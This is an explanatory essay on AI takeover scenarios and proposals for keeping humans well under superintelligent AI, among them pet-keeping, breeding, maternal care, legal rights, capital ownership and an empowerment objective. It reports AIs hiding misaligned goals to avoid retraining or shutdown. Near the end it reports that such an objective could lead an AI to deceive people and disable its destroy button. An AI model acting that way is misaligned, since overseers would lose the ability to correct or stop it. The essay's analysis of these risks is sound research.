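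A pet doesn't have to be useful, so if an AI kept people for company, their treatment would depend on V, the value it placed on their wellbeing. To treat them well, the AI would have to care about people, and specifically about their flourishing rather than something that only resembles it.

### How little care might be enough

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly*, a forum post, reprints a debate between the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. Christiano points out that people care a little about what weaker creatures want. People kill cows when they benefit from it, but not for trivial reasons. He thinks humanity would use much more than a millionth of its resources to protect weak creatures. An AI might be far less kind than humanity and still keep people well, because it could have far more resources.

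The Sun gives off about 380 trillion trillion watts. An AI that captured all of it and used a trillionth for people would give them 380 trillion watts, about 19 times what humanity uses today.

The same share would provide much less at the start. If an AI controlled only the 20 trillion watts humanity uses now, a trillionth would give people 20 watts, and a single human body needs about 100. A millionth would give them 20 million watts, enough for about 8,000 people at today's average use. A slightly kind AI is therefore most dangerous before it expands beyond Earth, while people still use much of what it could take. Christiano himself thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions, and names rapid industrialisation and conflict as possible causes.

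He expects AI to have some kindness because humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, have some. Human kindness evolved without anyone aiming for it, whereas developers train AI to imitate kind people and behave in ways people like. He finds one counterargument persuasive. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly unintelligent, but developers keep training a model as it becomes more capable. If kindness is a serious disadvantage in that training, it will eventually disappear.

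One species provides little evidence either way. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it far more likely that AI will kill everyone. They treat the alternatives as niche scenarios in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Caring about something other than flourishing people

Soares accepts that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubts that it would choose that way. He says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. Likewise, an AI might rather turn people into something else than give them what they want now.

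Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (If Anyone Builds It) that even people who want to preserve nature might remove parasites that eat other animals alive. They argue that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that wants free people to get what they want. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years, or count nearly every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these as examples, not predictions.

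The examples show that caring about people could mean many things, but not how likely each meaning is. An AI trained on human writing would probably understand what people mean by a good life. Soares worries that it could understand this perfectly and still prefer something else. He and Yudkowsky think developers might one day solve this problem by directing an AI toward whatever people are trying to achieve, without listing every human value, but they don't believe today's training methods can do this reliably.

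### Breeding and shaping people

If an AI liked a particular human trait, it could produce more people with it. The forum post *Are we the Wolves now?* imagines an AI selectively breeding people, the way humans turned wolves into dogs. The AI might favour people who are docile, calm or good at one kind of thinking, or small people who use fewer resources. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* uses the same comparison and describes human dependence and domestication as far more likely than annihilation. Both pieces are speculative. Wolves became dogs because they lived with people for thousands of years, and that isn't evidence that an AI would want to breed humans.

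Ordinary breeding would also be slow. The change in a trait per generation is roughly its heritability, the share of its variation that parents pass on through their genes, multiplied by how far the chosen parents exceed the average. If docility has a heritability of 0.3 and only the more docile half of people have children, those parents are about 0.8 standard deviations above average, and their children would average 0.24 above it. At 28 years per generation, it would take over 230 years to make the average person as docile as the top 2% are now.

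Other methods could be faster. The post mentions gene editing and artificial wombs, and a reader suggests in a comment that an AI could shape people within their lifetimes by rewarding and punishing them.

An AI that kept people could harm them the way buyers harm flat-faced dogs, by favoring a trait that is bad for them. Unlike many of those buyers, a very capable AI might foresee all the harm the trait would do. But if it cared only slightly about people, even a mild liking for the trait would outweigh that harm in its decision, and its foresight would not protect them.

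An AI could also select people who were content to be kept. They might be healthy and happy, and would pass most welfare tests. *Are we the Wolves now?* asks whether this would even be bad. Such selection would at least be a form of decoupling, because the AI would no longer need to offer people a life they would otherwise have chosen. These people would have had no say in what they came to want.

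The answers to the six questions are mixed for human companions. An AI attached to particular people would lose something if they fell ill, and it could probably judge their wellbeing better than an owner can judge a dog's. But an AI that liked humanity in general might prefer many people in poor conditions to fewer in good ones. One that liked only certain people might ignore the rest, as many dog owners ignore shelter dogs. Unless other AIs intervened, no outsider could stop an AI from changing people to suit its taste.

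### Hinton's proposal for a mother's care

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants AI to care for people as a mother cares for her baby. He presented the idea at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton expects capable AI to try to stay alive and gain control, whatever its other goals. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He thinks most AI mothers wouldn't want to remove their maternal instincts, because they wouldn't want people to die.

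Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton didn't know how to build such an instinct. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said his proposal was the wrong way to frame the problem, arguing that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, suggested building collaborative relationships between people and AI instead of trying to instil human values.

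A mother's care has advantages over an owner's because it doesn't depend on her baby being useful or better company than another baby. The baby's control over her is narrow, though. It can get her to feed it but can't decide where the family lives. Mothers also usually help their children become independent, whereas an AI that treated adults as babies might never help them do so. Hinton noted that mothers care for their babies because of social pressure as well as instinct. An AI more powerful than everyone else might face no such pressure.

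### A small network that learned to care

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) tries to put the proposal into practice in a tiny simulated world. He argues that an AI has to learn care before it can act as a mother, so he treats the AI as a child and has another network raise it. When somebody asks for water, the child network can bring it or earn a reward by continuing its own task. The water has to arrive within two time steps, and it may be poisoned.

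The child network learns to score each action from 0 to 1 according to how acceptable it is for the people it affects. It may choose only actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring ones if none do. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the network has to replace the water first. Continuing its own task would harm nobody immediately but leave too little time to help safely.

Suppose bringing clean water is worth 3 to the network and scores 1, while continuing its task is worth 10 and scores 0.2. If the network multiplied value by score, it would bring the water, because 3 is more than 2. But if the task's value rose to 20, its product would be 4, and the network would continue the task. Under Balogh's rule, the network brings the water however much its own task is worth. An ordinary keeper weighs V against every other gain, whereas this rule excludes the listed harms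 from that comparison.

After training, the protected networks completed 270 speech episodes without saying a harmful word and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. Balogh had specified the harms in their world in advance, and the guarantees covered only 27 combinations of situation and action. The networks couldn't remove the rule, and Balogh has no general result on whether a network would choose to keep it, so Hinton's claim that an AI mother wouldn't want to give up her instinct remains untested.

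### Sparrow's objection to a kind master

Sparrow argues that even a perfectly kind AI would take away people's freedom. He draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, as developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit. One party dominates another, on Pettit's definition, to the extent that it

1. can interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in choices the other is in a position to make.

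Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of what the people affected see as their interests. A law needn't dominate citizens, because they can contest it in court or vote out the government that passed it, but a kind dictator's decree does dominate them, even if they benefit from it.

Under the rival idea of negative liberty, someone is free as long as nobody actually interferes with them. A dog whose owner always leaves the gate open is free by that standard, but not on Pettit's view, because its owner could close the gate at any time.

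Sparrow argues that people would need some way to stop a friendly AI if they disagreed with it, even if it consulted them first and acted only in their interests, and that a superintelligent AI could defeat any attempt. He doesn't think a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people would be enough, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. To preserve human freedom, the AI would have to be designed so that it could never want to harm people. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and warns that an AI with fixed goals might also have a fixed and mistaken idea of what is good for people.

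He also uses Pettit's eyeball test. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are much richer. People who lived at an AI's mercy would have reason to please it, as dogs please their owners. Even a well-fed American slave had reason to please an owner who could sell his wife, although slaveholders claimed to look after their property.

### Would a good life as a pet be enough?

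The simplest answer to Sparrow is that being a happy pet is better than being dead. Freedom from domination matters, but so do health, friendship and pleasure. Small children and some severely ill people depend on others for almost everything, and their lives are still worth living. If an AI cared enough to keep people well but not enough to share power with them, most people would presumably prefer living under it to extinction.

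Pettit's definition also leaves out how likely an AI is to use its power. By this definition, people are dominated whether the AI has treated them well for a thousand years or threatens them every day, though the difference would matter a great deal to someone planning their life. Sparrow could reply that courts and relatives can protect children and patients from their carers, but nobody could protect humanity from a superintelligence.

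Sparrow accepts that becoming AI's pets might be justified in some circumstances, despite the loss of freedom, but says people should see the prospect as a threat and not a promise. His argument is mainly about whether to build superintelligent AI at all. Until it exists, people may still be able to stop or wait, so the prospect of a well-kept life can be a poor reason to go ahead. If it already exists and nobody can control it, a well-kept life can be a good outcome because the alternative may be worse.

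### Legal rights for AI and the gains from trade

Property and law could protect people without requiring AI to care about them. Some writers propose extending legal rights to AI agents as well, including the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI whose goals differ from its developer's has little reason to reveal this today, because the developer could retrain it or shut it down. An AI that could earn and keep money could pursue its goals openly. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI can suffer.

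Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips and is about as capable as a person. If it steals metal, the authorities may shut it down. If it has the right to work and own property, it can buy far more metal without that risk, and the people it trades with also gain. Supporters add that people would lose little by granting these rights if AI turned out to share human goals, because such an AI could give its income away.

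Let *y* be what an AI can gain under the law, W what it would gain by seizing everything, and *p* its chance of succeeding. If failure leaves it with nothing, obeying the law is better as long as

*y* > *p*W.

With *y* at 100 and W at 1,000, the AI obeys if its chance of success is below 10%. Without legal rights, *y* may be close to zero, so even a very small chance would be worth taking.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends making AI systems very risk averse, paying them for their work and building institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them. Risk aversion would raise the threshold for disobeying. An AI that valued the square root of its wealth would obey until its chance of success reached about 32%. Credible contracts matter because a promised payment can't influence an AI that expects people to break the promise.

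The terms would change as AI became more powerful. If an AI that isn't risk averse had a 90% chance of success, its legal share would have to be at least 900 of the 1,000 to keep the peace. Critics call this bargain extortion. Supporters answer that AI would make the economy so much larger that people could live comfortably on a small share. They also argue that people would be less of an obstacle as they became less powerful, just as hunter-gatherers rarely stand in the way of anyone's plans today. But wild animals rarely stand in the way either, and people still destroy their habitats to build farms and roads.

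An AI might benefit from some crimes even when it could bargain instead. If it would gain from a pandemic, for example, it could start one secretly without first offering people a chance to buy it off. Critics also doubt that laws would work as well among AIs as among people, because most people follow social norms without calculating whether they benefit. If AIs did not have this habit, even the judges and police would need constant supervision. Supporters think good institutions could give AIs enough incentive to cooperate, since people and countries with very different values already do. Their argument is most convincing while people can still punish an AI that breaks the rules.

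### Living off capital

If people own the land, factories and data centres that AI uses, they could live off the returns, as many retired people live off their savings. Ownership has an advantage over being a pet or a worker, because an owner is partly her own keeper. She can spend her income on her own health, friends and education, even if no AI gains from her wellbeing.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that labour-replacing AI will make factories and data centres more important relative to people, reduce society's incentive to care about people and strengthen whoever already holds power. But *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people would probably lose their dominant position even if they owned everything at the start.

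The essay compares human owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, often peacefully. Factories earned more than farmland, and most of the growth went to new firms that landowners hadn't invested in. Investors today also find it hard to buy a share in every new company, especially those that grow quickly without outside money.

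Landlords could take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus because they knew roughly what a field would yield. They didn't know what a factory would yield, so industrialists kept more of the gains. AI agents could build up capital in the same way if they understood new businesses better than their human investors did. Shareholders also struggle to control managers, and would struggle more if the managers were faster and more intelligent than the shareholders.

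Small losses of ownership add up. Suppose people start out owning all the capital in an economy that doubles each period, and their share falls by a tenth each time. After ten periods, they would own 35% of the capital but be about 357 times richer than at the start. After 50 periods, they would own only 0.5%. The essay accepts that people might live in great abundance while losing control of the economy. The comparison with aristocrats is also imperfect, because aristocrats lost their position to other humans, who shared their needs and often married into their families.

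### When owners can't enforce their claims

Owners also need someone to enforce their property rights. A person too weak to fight off a thief can call the police, but a wild animal has no legal claim to the forest it lives in. People might end up in the animal's position if AI ran the police and the courts and no longer needed human cooperation.

People could also lose their property legally. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934. Most of the loss came under American laws that divided tribal land into private plots and opened much of the rest to settlers. Many of the new private owners then sold their plots or lost them for unpaid taxes. Very capable AI firms could gain people's property through contracts the owners didn't understand, or by lobbying for laws that favoured the firms.

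An AI that wants somebody's land gains from the land, not from the owner's wellbeing. If it has to buy the land, it needs her agreement, but a desperate owner may sell for less than a flourishing one. Trade therefore gives her something to bargain with, but it doesn't make her flourishing valuable to the AI. She can protect herself better if she has enough other income to refuse to sell.

Votes create a more direct incentive, because a government is more likely to be re-elected if voters think they are doing well. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* predicts that humans will keep political power longer than economic power, and that welfare states could pass on much of the wealth that AI produces. But because the government's payoff would depend on perceived wellbeing, politicians could win votes without improving anyone's health if persuading voters came to cost less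 than improving hospitals.

People would also need to keep the vote mostly to themselves. If each AI copy could vote and the number of copies doubled every year from one million, AI voters would outnumber today's human population in about 13 years. Supporters of legal rights for AI can avoid this by granting property rights without votes. Human votes would still protect people only if the officials and machines that carried out the government's decisions obeyed it.

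### Making human power the AI's objective

Developers could instead try to make an AI's payoff depend on how much power people have. Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a formula for this in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The formula counts the goals people could achieve if they chose to, so the AI doesn't need to know what anyone currently wants.

For each possible goal, the AI estimates C, the chance that a person who pursued it would achieve it, with a discount for delay. With the setting that Heitzig and Potham consider natural, the person's power is

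I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + …).

Someone who can reliably achieve any one of eight goals has three bits of power, and doubling the number of goals adds one bit. Squaring C gives more weight to reliable options, so two goals they are sure to achieve give one bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give zero.

The AI then combines everyone's power:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …).

The number ξ determines how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. If ξ is 1, two people with three bits of power each have a combined score of 2. If one has five bits and the other has one, the total is the same but the score falls to 0.91. The AI therefore usually prefers to share power equally among people.

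The formula protects any one person only up to a point. With ξ at 3, no gain to seven other people can justify reducing someone from two possible goals to one, but the formula would allow this if eight others each went from two goals to more than four. To protect one person's last choice against gains to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33.

In the final step, the AI estimates P at each later time, giving heavy weight to periods of low human power and penalising uncertainty. It then tends to choose actions with higher long-term scores, but not always the highest, because the measure may be wrong.

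Heitzig and Potham show that such an AI would behave usefully in simple situations. If people made mistakes 10% of the time and the discount for delay was typical, it would ask them to confirm an order once before acting. It would also limit the number of options it offered so as not to overwhelm them, and make binding promises where it could, because people can plan better when they know how it will behave.

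### The side effects its designers admit

The same objective could lead the AI to deceive people. For example, it might encourage a false belief that others will cooperate if people would not cooperate without that belief. It might gain more power than it gave people, for instance by making discoveries that only it could understand. It could also take power from some people and give it to others, or withhold things that people might use to harm themselves.

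In most of the cases Heitzig and Potham examined, the AI would disable a button that let people destroy it, because using the button would permanently deprive them of its help. The AI would usually let people pause it, but not if it expected them to pause or destroy it too often, or if they depended on it too much. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that all these effects are undesirable, since each occurs only when it increases human power as the formula measures it. They call for independent experts to look for ways the approach could fail, and they haven't yet tested the approach in large, realistic environments.

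The formula measures what people can achieve, which is only part of flourishing. A lonely person in constant pain may still be able to achieve many goals. The AI also has no automatic reason to keep people able to manage without it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against people, so that it prepares them for its failure.

Sparrow's objection applies here too. An AI that disabled its destroy button for people's benefit would still dominate them by Pettit's definition, because they couldn't overrule it. Its promises would make people freer only if the AI couldn't break those promises or people could enforce them.
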